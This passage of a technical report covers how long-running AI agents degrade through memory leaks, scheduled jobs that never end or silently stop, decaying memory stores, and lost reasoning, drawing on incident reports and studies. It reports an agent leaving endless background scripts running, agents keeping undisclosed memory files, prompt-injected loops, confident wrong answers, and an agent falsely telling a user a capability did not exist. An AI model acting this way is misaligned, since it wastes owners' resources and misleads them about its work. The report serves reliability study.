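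Controllers first blamed the communication problem on bad weather at the ground station in Canberra, then suspected the antenna's aim or the radio hardware. The memory shortage also drained Spirit's batteries. The suspended task held a lock on the file system, and the shutdown routine waited indefinitely for that lock, so the rover stayed awake at night. Three Martian days after the failure, the team regained control with an emergency command, kept from an earlier mission, that started the computer without the flash file system. The team later deleted leftover files (about a thousand, according to an article reposted by Information Security News) and then erased the flash completely. Science work resumed on the fifteenth day.

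The team then decided that controllers would stop all science and engineering activities on either Mars rover if its free memory fell to 800 KB. New software also cleared the entries of deleted files at start-up. The engineers recognized that the file-system program should have had a fixed memory cap from the beginning, but decided against adding one on Mars. A cap could have exposed other untested behavior, and testing it would have taken time from a short mission.

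Both accounts have enough detail to answer the five questions from the accident theories:

| Question | Kinesis | Spirit |
|---|---|---|
| When did the condition enter? | When designers gave each server a thread for every other server; no date is public | During development, when engineers let the file-system program take memory without limit |
| What margin hid it? | The unused threads below the operating system's limit | About 4 MB of free memory |
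| What signal existed? | The thread count on any front-end server | Free-memory readings from the rover and from a rehearsal on the ground |
| Who could have seen it? | An engineer who knew both the thread design and the plans for the fleet | The few software engineers who knew that the readings existed |
| What was the trigger? | A routine addition of servers; a later one would have done the same | A test that created many files; other file-creating work would have done the same |

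Spirit is the clearer case of a missed warning. The rover had been sending its free-memory readings to Earth, but in a format the usual analysis tools did not read, and nobody examined them until after the failure. Data from the rehearsal already showed memory declining. Some developers knew that the file-system program could take extra memory and had planned to study this during testing before choosing final settings, but on a three-year schedule they never got to it. AWS's account of the Kinesis failure does not mention any earlier record of thread counts, so the fault there was probably that nobody measured them. An engineer who knew the design, the fleet size and the limit could still have calculated how many more servers would fit. Cognito's login failures would have been much harder to predict, because the bug in its buffers appeared only when Kinesis was down for hours.

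### Session files in an agent harness

Agents have produced the same kind of growth in ordinary use. Most of the evidence consists of bug reports about OpenClaw, the open-source harness described earlier, which show what happened on particular machines but not how often it happens. The most authoritative source is the developers' note on one of their own repairs, OpenClaw's *fix: unify session maintenance and cron run pruning*. The harness kept a list of all its sessions in one file, which grew without bound. Every heartbeat turn rewrote the whole file several times. Once the file passed 50 MB, reading it blocked the program's other work for so long that messages from the chat service Telegram timed out. To the owner, this would have looked like a broken chat connection. The repair removed entries that had not changed for 30 days and capped the list at the 500 most recent.

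A cap of 500 sessions would not have helped in OpenClaw's public issue 55334, because that installation had only 188. According to the report, which Wu Long relays in *When Your Agent Slowly Eats All the Memory*, the gateway, the harness's always-running program, started at about 200 MB of memory. It reached 660 MB after seven minutes and 850 MB after half an hour, and had stopped responding by the end of the hour. Its list still held 118 finished sessions from scheduled jobs and sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts for part of a task. Each session carried its own 41 KB copy of the agent's skills, which are instructions for particular kinds of work. The disk also held 153 transcripts that belonged to no session.

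Wu Long blames these leftovers for the growth, but the duplicated skills (6.4 MB) and stray transcripts (36.4 MB) total only about 43 MB, while memory grew by 650 MB in the first half hour. The gateway may have held many copies of the same data, or it may have had a second leak that is not identified in the report. The growth also slowed. It averaged about 66 MB a minute at first and 8 MB a minute after that, so an estimate of the time left would have depended heavily on when somebody made it.

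The blog post *Silent Resource Exhaustion* describes two more OpenClaw issues. In one, the harness pruned the transcripts of heartbeat sessions but let those of ordinary conversations grow indefinitely. In the other, an owner could set the token reserve as high as the whole context window. The calculated threshold for compaction then fell below zero, so compaction never ran. Neither fault produced an error message. Another user's report, reposted as *Gateway memory leak*, describes a gateway whose memory use grew from 389 MB to 14.7 GB in about four days on a computer with 24 GB. At that average rate of about 3.6 GB a day, it would have used up the remaining memory in less than three more days. The user worked around the leak by killing the gateway at 4 a.m. every day and letting it restart.

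These reports are second-hand, and nobody has independently measured their memory figures. But they describe the same basic mechanism as the developers' note, in which the harness creates a record for every short run and never removes it. Records accumulate fastest in setups with many scheduled jobs and sub-agents. ClawHub's *Session Hygiene*, the description of a user-written cleanup add-on, mentions busy installations with more than 7,000 sessions within weeks.

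OpenClaw's developers have since dealt with part of the problem. According to OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and disk controls*, the harness now removes the sessions of isolated scheduled runs after 24 hours by default. OpenClaw's *Gateway service and process* describes warnings for high memory use and fast growth, along with a list of the largest session files. These warnings do not restart anything, so they help only if somebody reads them.

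### Memory growth at Gradient Labs

Gradient Labs' *Anatomy of an AI agent incident* (2025) gives a fuller account of a production incident at the company, which sells a customer-service agent. The company runs each customer conversation as a long-lived process in Temporal, a system that saves a process's state so that it can pause and resume. Late one weekend evening, an alert reported unusually high memory use across the agent's containers, the isolated environments in which its software ran. The engineers could not tell when the growth had begun. On working days they kept deploying new versions, and every deployment restarted the containers and reset memory use. These deployments had accidentally hidden the growth, as the Sunday job that archived logs had done on the test server.

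The pattern looked like a memory leak, so the engineers searched their own code for data that it failed to release, but found nothing. A profiler, a tool that shows which parts of a program use memory, showed that they should look at Temporal's cache of conversation histories. To test this, they gave the containers five times as much memory, and memory use kept growing but then leveled off. When they cut the cache to a tenth of its size, memory use leveled off much lower. A true leak would have kept growing in both tests. The cache's maximum size was larger than the container's memory, so the containers had been crashing before the cache was full.

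Making the cache smaller stopped the crashes but later made the agent slower. The engineers first blamed the delay on an outage that day at one of the company's model providers. When the delay returned the next day without an outage, they found that tasks were waiting up to ten times as long to start, and sometimes longer, because very few containers were running. Google's hosting service adds containers according to web requests, events and processor use, and the agent generated little of any of these. Until the cache fix, the service had kept the number of containers up by replacing the ones that crashed. The engineers solved the problem within an hour by raising the minimum number of containers.

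This is direct evidence from a working agent, although companies choose what to include when they write about their own incidents. Both failures came from ordinary server software under an agent's workload, and the model played no part in either. This supports applying lessons from servers to agents, at least for memory and processes.

### Programs that language models write

Agents also write programs and leave them running, so the memory available on an agent's machine may depend on how that code behaves after days of use. For *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) had the code-generation tool Bolt write four small web services, including an image converter and a password manager for credit cards. All four passed functional tests, but memory use rose in each of them over 50 hours of handling requests.

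A larger experiment followed in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2026). The team had Bolt, ChatGPT and Gemini each write the same four services, in JavaScript, Python and Rust respectively, and ran all 12 programs for 48 hours. Memory use rose significantly in 11 of them, by 1.3 to 4.4 MB an hour. Response time and throughput got worse in some programs and stayed stable in others. When the team reviewed the code for likely causes, they found that some programs stored records with no rule for deleting them, and that one image converter could leave temporary files behind when a conversion failed.

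The team compared three of the generated programs with three human-written Python programs from GitHub that did roughly the same jobs, and memory grew faster in the human-written program each time. Memory grew by 8.2 MB an hour in the human-written image converter and 3.7 in the generated one. The rates were 3.3 and 2.3 for the process monitors, and 5.0 and 2.8 for the programs that check whether a service is online. Three pairs are too few for a general conclusion, and the programs in each pair differed in design and libraries. Still, the results give an owner no reason to trust a long-running script more because a person wrote it.

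The measurements are rough. Santos and colleagues recorded memory use for the whole server, so some of the growth may have come from the operating system or other background activity. The process monitor results support this possibility, because memory rose with all three versions although the code review found no clear way for them to accumulate data. Growth rates also varied widely between the two experiments. With the credit-card service that Bolt wrote in JavaScript, memory grew by about 38 MB an hour in the first and 1.9 MB an hour in the second, which spaced requests ten times as far apart.

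None of these tests lasted long enough to reach a limit. In the 2026 experiment, memory use grew fastest with the human-written image converter, and the server used an average of about 2 GB of its 16 GB while running it. If memory use kept growing at 8.2 MB an hour, the remaining 14 GB would last about 70 days, so a developer who tested the program for two days would have seen it work normally.

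## Scheduled jobs that never end or quietly stop

Background scripts and scheduled jobs can keep running after they are no longer needed, using up memory, disk space and money, or they can stop while everyone assumes they are still running. A script that leaks a little memory every hour does serious harm only if it is still running months later, but often nobody has decided how long it should run. Several safeguards against endless jobs can also stop jobs that somebody still needs, so designers have to weigh one failure against the other.

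### Work that continues without a purpose

The most detailed evidence from agents comes from *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week study of six OpenClaw agents described earlier. One of its tests began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. Shapira and colleagues then tried four times to cause a real loop, each time through a Discord request from someone who did not own the agents.

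The researcher first asked an agent called Ash to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one such file, checked it at lengthening intervals for about three minutes, and stopped. The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and watch the same file for staleness, so that every check would change the file. Ash started two infinite loops as background shell scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced "Setup Complete". When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and scripts that would be hard to kill later. But it left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

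In the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the copy's. After about six minutes, Flux realized its mistake and ended the conversation. Finally, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for about an hour, designing a protocol for coordinating agents in that time, and then stopped the scheduled jobs that had kept the exchange going. Flux had also set up a job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

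Both conversations ended without anyone stepping in, but the shell scripts had no way to end. This is probably because every new message gives the model another chance to stop, whereas a shell script repeats its commands without the model. The wording of the requests may also have mattered, since the request that Ash finished cleanly said when to stop and the one that produced the endless scripts did not. One trial of each can't show that the wording made the difference, but an accident during the team's ordinary use of the agents also suggests that wording matters. An owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it repeatedly replied to messages it had already answered. The team took several days to get the instruction right, first asking the agent to devise its own way of tracking replies and later restricting it to unread mail.

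In another test, a researcher who did not own the agents Doug and Mira asked each to remember all of their conversations. Each agent created a file for that researcher and added every later exchange to it, without telling the owner. The owner, who was monitoring the server for the test, saw storage use rise each time. The researcher then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 MB, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. Those ten attachments totaled only about 100 MB, or 0.5% of a 20 GB disk, so the mail server probably reached a smaller limit of its own. Nothing in the test suggests that the memory files caused the failure.

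The team didn't measure failure rates. They provoked most of these cases deliberately and let outsiders message the agents directly, which OpenClaw's developers advise against. The agents also rarely created scheduled jobs unless their owners told them to, so an agent left alone may be less likely to fill its machine with jobs than one asked to do continuing work, such as watching a file or remembering every conversation. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which prompt injection (instructions planted in material that an agent reads) caused infinite loops more than 80% of the time. That rate measures how well an attack works, so it can't be used to estimate how often loops arise in normal use.

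### Work that stops without notice

The agents in the study also had the opposite problem, with scheduled jobs frequently failing to run in the first days. People restarted jobs or messaged an agent to check its email until an OpenClaw upgrade on February 10 resolved the errors. Shapira and colleagues do not name the bug. The upgrade did not fix every scheduling bug, since OpenClaw's release notes for the later version 2026.2.12 list repairs for jobs that skipped runs, jobs that ran twice, and a single bad job that could break all the others.

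The developers' note *fix(cron): prevent recomputeNextRuns from skipping due jobs in onTimer* describes how a scheduler could skip a job. The scheduler stored the time of each job's next run. When its timer fired, it recalculated those times before looking for due jobs. This moved a job that was already due to its following slot, so the scheduler found nothing to run. The same thing could happen at the next slot, and an owner who checked the schedule would still have seen an upcoming run. In the developers' test, a timer that fired just 5 milliseconds late was enough to cause the skip.

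A schedule can also stop without its owner realizing. *OpenClaw 6.1 Cron In-Memory Persistence Bug* (yaohehe, 2026) describes an upgrade after which the file on disk still listed 11 enabled jobs, but the running gateway had loaded none of them. The user noticed when a 6 a.m. job did not run, and needed 24 hours to understand why. According to Swarms' *Failure Handling and Monitoring*, earlier versions of the agent-building framework stopped a schedule permanently after a single error, and the command that had started it returned normally.

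Ordinary cloud services can fail in the same way. *Scheduled trigger stops firing silently, survives every documented remediation*, a forum post from August 2026, describes a job on Atlassian's platform that should have run every five minutes but stopped for about 36 hours, missing roughly 430 runs. The app used this job to retry failed work, so that work stayed in the queue. Neither the app nor its customers' administrators received a signal. The job eventually resumed, and the developer who wrote the post could not tell why.

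### The missing backups at GitLab

The best-documented case of a quiet stop comes from GitLab, which hosts software projects. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a job that was supposed to copy the company's main database every 24 hours, using a program called pg_dump, and upload the copy to Amazon's storage service. GitLab's software package chose the pg_dump version by inspecting the database files on the same machine. The job ran on a server with no database files, so the package defaulted to version 9.2. The live database used version 9.6, and the mismatch made pg_dump stop with an error.

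The scheduler sent emails when the job failed, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the sender authentication it expected under a standard called DMARC. Nobody at GitLab knew that the backups were failing until they needed one.

On the evening of January 31, heavy load interrupted the copying of data from the main database to its standby. Some of the load came from spam, and some from a background job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account because a troll had reported the employee for abuse. Engineers wiped the standby to rebuild it, but the rebuilding program hung without any useful output. While they were trying to fix this, the main database failed to restart because its maximum number of connections was set to 8,000, a setting that had caused no problems for almost a year. The engineers lowered it, but the rebuild still hung. One of them suspected leftover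 files and tried to wipe the standby's data directory again, but ran the command on the main server. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but the command had already deleted about 300 GB.

The storage that should have held the daily backups was empty. GitLab normally deleted old backups, so a working cleanup job may have removed the last good copies after the backup job had stopped making new ones. GitLab had not enabled disk snapshots for its database servers either, because it assumed its other backups were enough. It recovered most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer had taken about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Copying the snapshot back took around 18 hours. GitLab lost the database changes made after the snapshot, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

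GitLab also concluded that nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for them. It planned to monitor the backups, automatically test restoring them, and make one person responsible for protecting the data. The restore test is the strongest of these measures, because it would also catch a backup job that finishes normally but produces a useless file. An absence alert, which fires when an expected success message does not arrive, would have exposed the problem even though the mail server was rejecting the job's warnings.

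An agent's owner could easily repeat GitLab's failure, which involved no agent. If an agent reports problems by email and its mail login expires, the owner will get no emails, just as when nothing is wrong.

### Skipping a run or running it twice

The traditional Unix scheduler, cron, starts each job at its set time and does not track what happens next. After a crash, a scheduler may be unable to tell whether a job ran. It then has to risk either skipping the job or running it twice. Davidovič, in *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, explains how Google handles this choice. (The text is a chapter from the company's book on site reliability engineering, the practice of running software services with measured reliability targets.)

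Some jobs, such as deleting temporary files, are idempotent, which means that running them again does no harm. Sending a newsletter is not idempotent, and a monthly payroll run should be neither skipped nor repeated. Google's scheduler skips a job rather than risk running it twice, because an owner can start a missed job by hand but cannot take back a second newsletter. Davidovič adds that owners "can (and should!)" monitor their jobs. Without monitoring, skipping jobs would lead to more cases like GitLab's.

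Google reduces the uncertainty by running several copies of the scheduler, one of which, the leader, starts the jobs. Before starting a job, the leader notifies the other copies and waits for a majority to confirm. It notifies them again when the launch is complete. If the leader fails between the two notifications, its successor has to check whether the job started. It does this by looking up the launch's name, which includes the scheduled time. Without the time, the successor might not be able to match a finished run to the launch that was due, and might start the job again.

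An agent's actions are often harder to look up. If the connection drops while an agent is sending a chat message, there may be no record of whether the message arrived. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, the harness marks such a message as unknown and does not resend it automatically, since that could produce a duplicate. Like Google, OpenClaw's developers would rather risk skipping an action than repeating it.

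The fix to the email instruction in *Agents of Chaos* involved a similar tradeoff. Once the agent answered only unread mail, a second run no longer produced a second reply. But if opening a message marks it as read and the agent crashes before replying, later runs will skip that message.

A scheduler also needs a rule for jobs that came due while the machine was off. OpenClaw catches up on missed recurring jobs by default, and an owner can tell it to skip them instead. Nous Research's *Cron Internals*, the documentation for a harness called Hermes Agent, gives a more detailed rule. If a job's period is P, the harness treats a late run as an ordinary one for a grace time of

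G = min(2 hours, max(2 minutes, P / 2))

An hourly job therefore has 30 minutes of grace and a daily job has two hours. After that, the harness replaces the backlog with a single run, so a machine that was off for ten hours would run an hourly job only once when it came back. Under this design, a recurring job either runs at its slot or leaves a log entry explaining why it did not, so anyone who reads the log can find skipped runs.

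### Overlaps and retries

A job can also come due again before its previous run has finished. Ordinary cron doesn't prevent this, as GoDaddy's *Distributed cron for Rails apps with Sidekiq Scheduler* points out. A job that starts every 5 minutes and takes 12 will have up to three copies running at once. If the copies slow one another down, more of them overlap, until the machine runs out of memory or the model provider starts refusing calls.

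The usual protection against too many runs is a lock, which a run takes when it starts and releases when it ends. But if a run crashes while holding a lock that never expires, no later run can start and the job quietly stops. Locks that expire, called leases, avoid this. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes describe a different protection, in which scheduled, manual and catch-up runs share one limit on how many can run at once, and runs over the limit wait.

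Separate jobs can also interfere with each other when they start at the same time. Davidovič found that people who want a daily job commonly set it for midnight, which causes a surge when many teams share a data center. Google let its users write a question mark in place of the hour or minute so that the scheduler could spread those jobs out. Agents that share one provider account could cause the same surge if their owners all ask for a summary at 9 a.m.

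When a run fails, Swarms retries it at the next scheduled time and by default keeps retrying indefinitely. This suits a brief network fault, but a job with a wrong address will fail every time. OpenClaw uses backoff, in which the delay grows with each consecutive failure: 30 seconds, 1 minute, 5 minutes, 15 minutes and then 1 hour. A successful run resets the delay.

Since version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw has also disabled a recurring job after ten consecutive failures. If the hour-long delay repeats, a job due every minute would reach ten failures in a little over five hours. An overnight outage at the model provider could therefore disable a healthy job, which would stay off until somebody enabled it again, even after the provider recovered. OpenClaw warns the owner when it disables a job, but the same release notes list a fix for warnings that did not arrive if the owner had turned heartbeats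 off, a problem similar to the one with GitLab's emails.

Nous Research's Hermes Agent checks a job's configuration before calling the model, so a job with revoked credentials, for example, uses no tokens. It sends one alert instead of one at every attempt. This spares the owner repeated messages, but an owner who misses the alert may not hear about the problem again.

### Deciding when a job should end

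A stop condition defines when work is finished. It can be a number of runs, a date or a fact about the world, such as a folder in which nothing has changed. Conditions based on facts about the world are the least dependable, because the job may change those facts, as Ash's timestamp did. A count or date is a useful backstop. Hermes Agent can limit a job to a set number of runs, and it turns off the scheduling tool during scheduled runs so that a job cannot create more jobs. Neither measure would stop an agent with command-line access from starting a script like Ash's, which ran outside the harness's scheduler.

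Timeouts can also fail to stop a job that never ends. By default, Hermes Agent ends a scheduled agent run after ten minutes without activity, but a run that keeps calling tools can continue for hours, so an agent caught in a loop may never time out. A limit on total running time would stop it, and a spending cap would at least limit the cost.

A job may also keep running after its output stops reaching anyone. Both harnesses now record separately whether a job ran and whether its output arrived, but OpenClaw does not count a failed delivery toward the ten failures that disable a job. A daily report to a deleted chat channel could therefore keep running and costing money until somebody looked at its history.

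The right choices depend on the job, as these invented examples show:

| Agent's job | After a missed run | If it runs twice | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up a database every night | Run once, as soon as possible | Uses extra space | Only when the owner retires the database |
| Answer new email | Run once, since unread mail is still waiting | May send duplicate replies | When the mailbox changes hands |
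| Send a morning news summary | Skip it if the day is nearly over | Sends a duplicate message | On a date that the reader can extend |
| Pay an invoice | Check with the owner first | May pay twice | After one confirmed payment |
| Watch a project's folder | Run once | Does little harm | On the project's last day |

No single default suits every job in the table. If every job expired after 30 days, both the folder watcher and the backup would stop. A job's owner usually knows which kind it is, but a harness can't reliably infer this from a schedule and a prompt. It would help to store the job's purpose, the name of a responsible person and an end or review date along with the schedule.

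Without that information, a harness has to rely on heuristics. OpenClaw, for example, disables every job tied to a session when someone archives it. This is a sensible way to clear out abandoned work, but restoring the session does not turn the jobs back on. If someone archives a conversation by mistake and restores it a minute later, its nightly backup will no longer run.

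## Agent memory that becomes less reliable with use

A memory store can stay within its size limit for months while the agent that depends on it gives worse and worse answers. Suppose an agent limits its summary of past conversations to 2,000 words. Whenever the summary gets too long, the model rewrites it, and each rewrite can omit details or make them less precise.

A fact goes through four stages before it affects an agent's work: writing, storage, retrieval and use. If a user mentions a library card number, the agent may leave it out of its notes, because it has to guess which details later tasks will need. A later edit to the notes may delete the number. A search may return the card number of the user's uncle instead, or the model may be given both numbers and pick the wrong one. The user may see the same wrong number whichever stage failed, but each stage needs a different repair.

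### AgingBench

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro et al., 2026) measures this decline with a benchmark called AgingBench and divides the decline into four mechanisms. Compression is the loss of details as an agent writes and rewrites its memory. Interference occurs when the right fact is still stored but similar entries keep the agent from using it. Revision failures occur when a fact changes and the agent answers with an old version. Maintenance failures follow an operation on the agent itself, such as replacing the model that writes its notes.

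Each run simulates a long series of conversations with one user. A program plants facts, adds competing ones such as the card numbers of the user's relatives, and keeps an answer key. The six scenarios are machine-learning research, lifestyle planning, project decisions, software development, a personal notebook, and a mix of travel, shopping and email. The team tested ten memory systems and six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each. In the main experiments, a history had 50 sessions and about 122,000 tokens. The basic facts all appeared in the first eight sessions, and the agent answered questions about them at ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50. A program scored each answer against the key using fixed rules, without a language model as judge.

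The table shows six of the ten systems, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both maintaining the memory and answering from it. Lower numbers are better. Compression is the share of sampled facts missing from memory at session 50. Interference is the drop in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts still in memory. Revision is the share of changed facts for which the agent gave a version other than the current one. Maintenance is the extra share of stored facts that disappeared when another model took over writing the memory at session 30, compared with a run that kept the same model.

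| Memory system | How it works | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Stores every exchange and searches for similar text | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS | Sorts exchanges into pages, topic summaries and a user profile | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| SimpleMem | Extracts short notes and searches them | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Self-managed | The model adds, edits and deletes notes in a notebook | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
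| Summarize | The model rewrites the whole memory after every session | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consolidating | Keeps the latest session word for word and summarizes the rest | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

No system has the lowest loss in every column. Naive RAG and MemoryOS keep everything, so they lose no facts but often answer with an outdated version. The Consolidating system rarely gave an outdated answer, but by session 50 it had lost 97% of the facts that never changed.

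Some of these results are uncertain. The main experiments sampled 144 facts for each system and model, and the Consolidating system had only about four left at session 50, so its interference score depends on those four. The maintenance loss for Summarize averaged 0.24 but varied widely between histories, with a standard deviation of 0.50. The tradeoff between mechanisms also nearly vanished when the self-managed notebook was paired with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Its losses were 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.00, each within about 0.05 of the best system in its column.

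A memory kept within a word budget can lose facts, as happened in the lifestyle scenario. In session 4 the user mentioned being loyal to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence, and the Summarize system recorded this. As the summary grew, the line moved from 40% of the way through the text at session 8 to 93% at session 30. In the next five sessions every rewrite exceeded the budget, and the software cut the excess from the end, including the line about VelvetEssence.

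GPT-4o mini, an older model, lost the same fact from its notebook in a different way. It recorded the brand as a store, so the closest note to a question about cosmetics was one about a neighbor's favorite brand, and from session 12 the agent answered with that brand. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. By session 50 the notebook had 126 notes, its most yet, and the agent confidently named the brand that the user's old roommate liked. A monitor that counted the notes at every session would have caught the mass deletion but not the earlier mistake.

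### Which failures a stronger model repairs

The effect of replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna throughout varied widely between memory systems. With the self-managed notebook, accuracy on the planted facts at session 50 rose from 19% to 87%. When the agent had no memory system and received the full history, accuracy rose from 8% to 94%. With Naive RAG it rose only from 58% to 62%, and with the Consolidating system it fell from 7% to 2%.

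Zhu and colleagues explain this by the model's role in each system. In the notebook, the model decides what to write and delete, so a better model makes better decisions. In Naive RAG, a separate search program chooses which passages the model sees, and a better model cannot use a passage that the search didn't return. The Consolidating system compresses the history into a summary about 2% as long, and a stronger model did not help there. GPT-4o mini, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost between 88% and 97% of the facts by session 50, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30%.

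Upgrading an agent's model can damage its existing memory. When the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a Consolidating memory that Haiku 4.5 had built, the share of stored facts still present at session 50 was 64 percentage points lower than when Haiku 4.5 kept writing. Haiku 5.5 was better at reading the memory but discarded far more when rewriting it. An owner who switches to a new model will probably test how well it answers questions, but may not check how it changes the memory over the next 20 sessions.

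Some questions remain hard for a model even when no information is missing. Given the full history of a fact with 30 successive versions, GPT-6 Luna identified the current value 83% of the time but counted the versions correctly only 6% of the time. With six versions, it counted correctly 92% of the time. If an agent needs a running total, such as the number of times a supplier has changed its price, it is safer to have ordinary code update a counter than to have the model count from the history.

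### Wrong answers that look complete

In the Naive RAG runs, the agent rarely said it did not know. As similar facts accumulated, it increasingly answered with somebody else's value, which looked just like a correct answer. The instruction to reply with only a name or number probably contributed to this.

The team therefore also turned some questions into tasks. For example, they asked for an email to the user's nutritionist about a meal plan instead of asking who the nutritionist was. Accuracy fell across the memory systems they tested, partly because a request for an email gives a search program less to match than a direct question does. Most of the failed replies were emails that looked finished but left the name out, contained a placeholder such as "[name]", or addressed the wrong person. Only a minority asked the user for the missing information. A placeholder is at least easy to spot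 if somebody reads the draft, but an agent working overnight may send the email before anyone does.

### Finding the stage that failed

AgingBench traces the source of errors by asking the agent the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent runs as usual. In the second, a perfect search replaces the agent's own and returns every stored item that contains the right answer or a competing one, without marking which is correct. In the third, the agent receives the original passages from the conversation, so neither its search nor its notes can cause a mistake. Each step removes one possible source of error, and the resulting gain in accuracy is an estimate of how much that source contributed.

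In an invented example, an agent answers 0.55 of the questions correctly as run, 0.70 with perfect retrieval and 0.95 with perfect context:

Reading error = 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15

Writing error = 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25

Use error = 1 − 0.95 = 0.05

The three errors add up to 0.45, the share of questions that the agent got wrong. In this case, the owner should first improve what the agent writes down, because a better search program could raise accuracy to 0.70 at most. The rest of the missing information is not in the store in a usable form.

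On one question about a budgeting app, six of seven memory systems named the same wrong bank, which was linked to the app of Alex, an acquaintance of the user. Perfect retrieval fixed the answer for three of them. The other three needed the original conversation. One of these, Mem0, had stored the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was, so no search could have helped.

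Zhu and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the method. They treat its results as pointing to a likely stage, because the stages can affect one another. The use error is also a minimum, because the third condition gives the model unusually clean material. When the team mixed the same passages into the text that agents with Mem0 had been reading, the use error at session 50 rose from 0.02 to 0.20. For memories that go into the prompt whole, there is no search to replace, so the team checked whether the right value was anywhere in the memory text. All of these tests require an answer key, which a working agent does not have unless its owner plants known facts, as in the monitoring probes discussed later.

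The benchmark's histories are also artificial. A program generated them, and the 50-session versions contain as many competing facts as the team would otherwise spread over 200 sessions. Some facts changed 23 times in 50 sessions, and few real preferences change that often. Most questions were direct requests for a name or number, so the scores overstate how well the systems would do on real tasks. In a check of the questions, 3.7% were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The results are good evidence that these mechanisms exist and that different ones affect different memory systems, but they can't be used to predict how many weeks a particular agent will stay reliable.

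### The Claude Code reasoning bug

In the spring of 2026, an accident at Anthropic caused Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to lose part of its working record. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about the agent to three separate changes in the harness, not to any change in the models.

When Claude works on a task, its earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so it can later see why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches a processed copy of recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. The copy expires after a period of inactivity, and the next request then has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) relays an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of context returned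 after an idle hour and used a significant part of their usage limit on one message.

On March 26, Anthropic released a change to reduce this cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and then go back to keeping everything. Because of a bug, it instead cleared all but the most recent block of reasoning on every later request, for as long as the program ran. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the harness cleared even the reasoning from the current piece of work. Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

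The change also undermined its own purpose. Each request now left out reasoning that the previous one had included, so it no longer matched the cached copy, and the servers had to process the conversation again. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and internal use. None of these caught the bug, which appeared only in sessions resumed after being left idle. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One involved message queues and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on April 10.

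Users noticed the problem first because some of them worked in the way that the tests left out. Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when the postmortem appeared, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Anthropic said that users' feedback and reproducible examples made the repairs possible, but the complaints were hard to interpret because the other two changes were causing trouble at about the same time. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 and reversed this on April 7. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep replies short, and removed it on April 20 after a broader test showed a 3% drop in quality. Each change affected different users on different dates, so the reports looked like normal variation at first.

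The five questions from accident theory have fairly clear answers here. The condition entered the software on March 26 and entered a particular session after its first idle hour. The code, the files and the visible conversation remained, and this margin let Claude continue plausibly without its reasoning. Users' complaints and extra cache misses were both signals while the bug was active, though Anthropic's account mentions no alarm on the misses. A user who resumed old sessions could see the symptoms. An engineer could have found the cause by comparing several successive requests from a resumed session. One request wasn't enough, because the first one after the idle hour was supposed to have its reasoning cleared. An automated reviewer might have found the bug before release, since Claude Opus 4.7 later identified it when it had access to all the relevant code, although Opus 4.6 did not.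 Resuming any idle session would have triggered the failure.

This is direct evidence from a widely used agent, but it comes mostly from sessions with a person at the keyboard, who can complain when the agent seems forgetful. In an automated pipeline, anyone who could complain may not be reading the agent's replies. InfoQ quotes a Reddit commenter who pointed out that a drop in quality there goes unnoticed until it causes trouble several tasks later.

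### What compaction loses

Compaction, which every long session eventually needs, can discard an agent's reasoning by design, as the Claude Code bug did by accident. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied a coding session in which the user wanted to fix unwanted line breaks in text copied from a terminal program. The agent, running on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, found a way to intercept and clean the copied text and decided to use it, but recorded this decision only in its reasoning. The session was compacted before the agent had written any of the code. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the program offered no way to intercept and clean the text.

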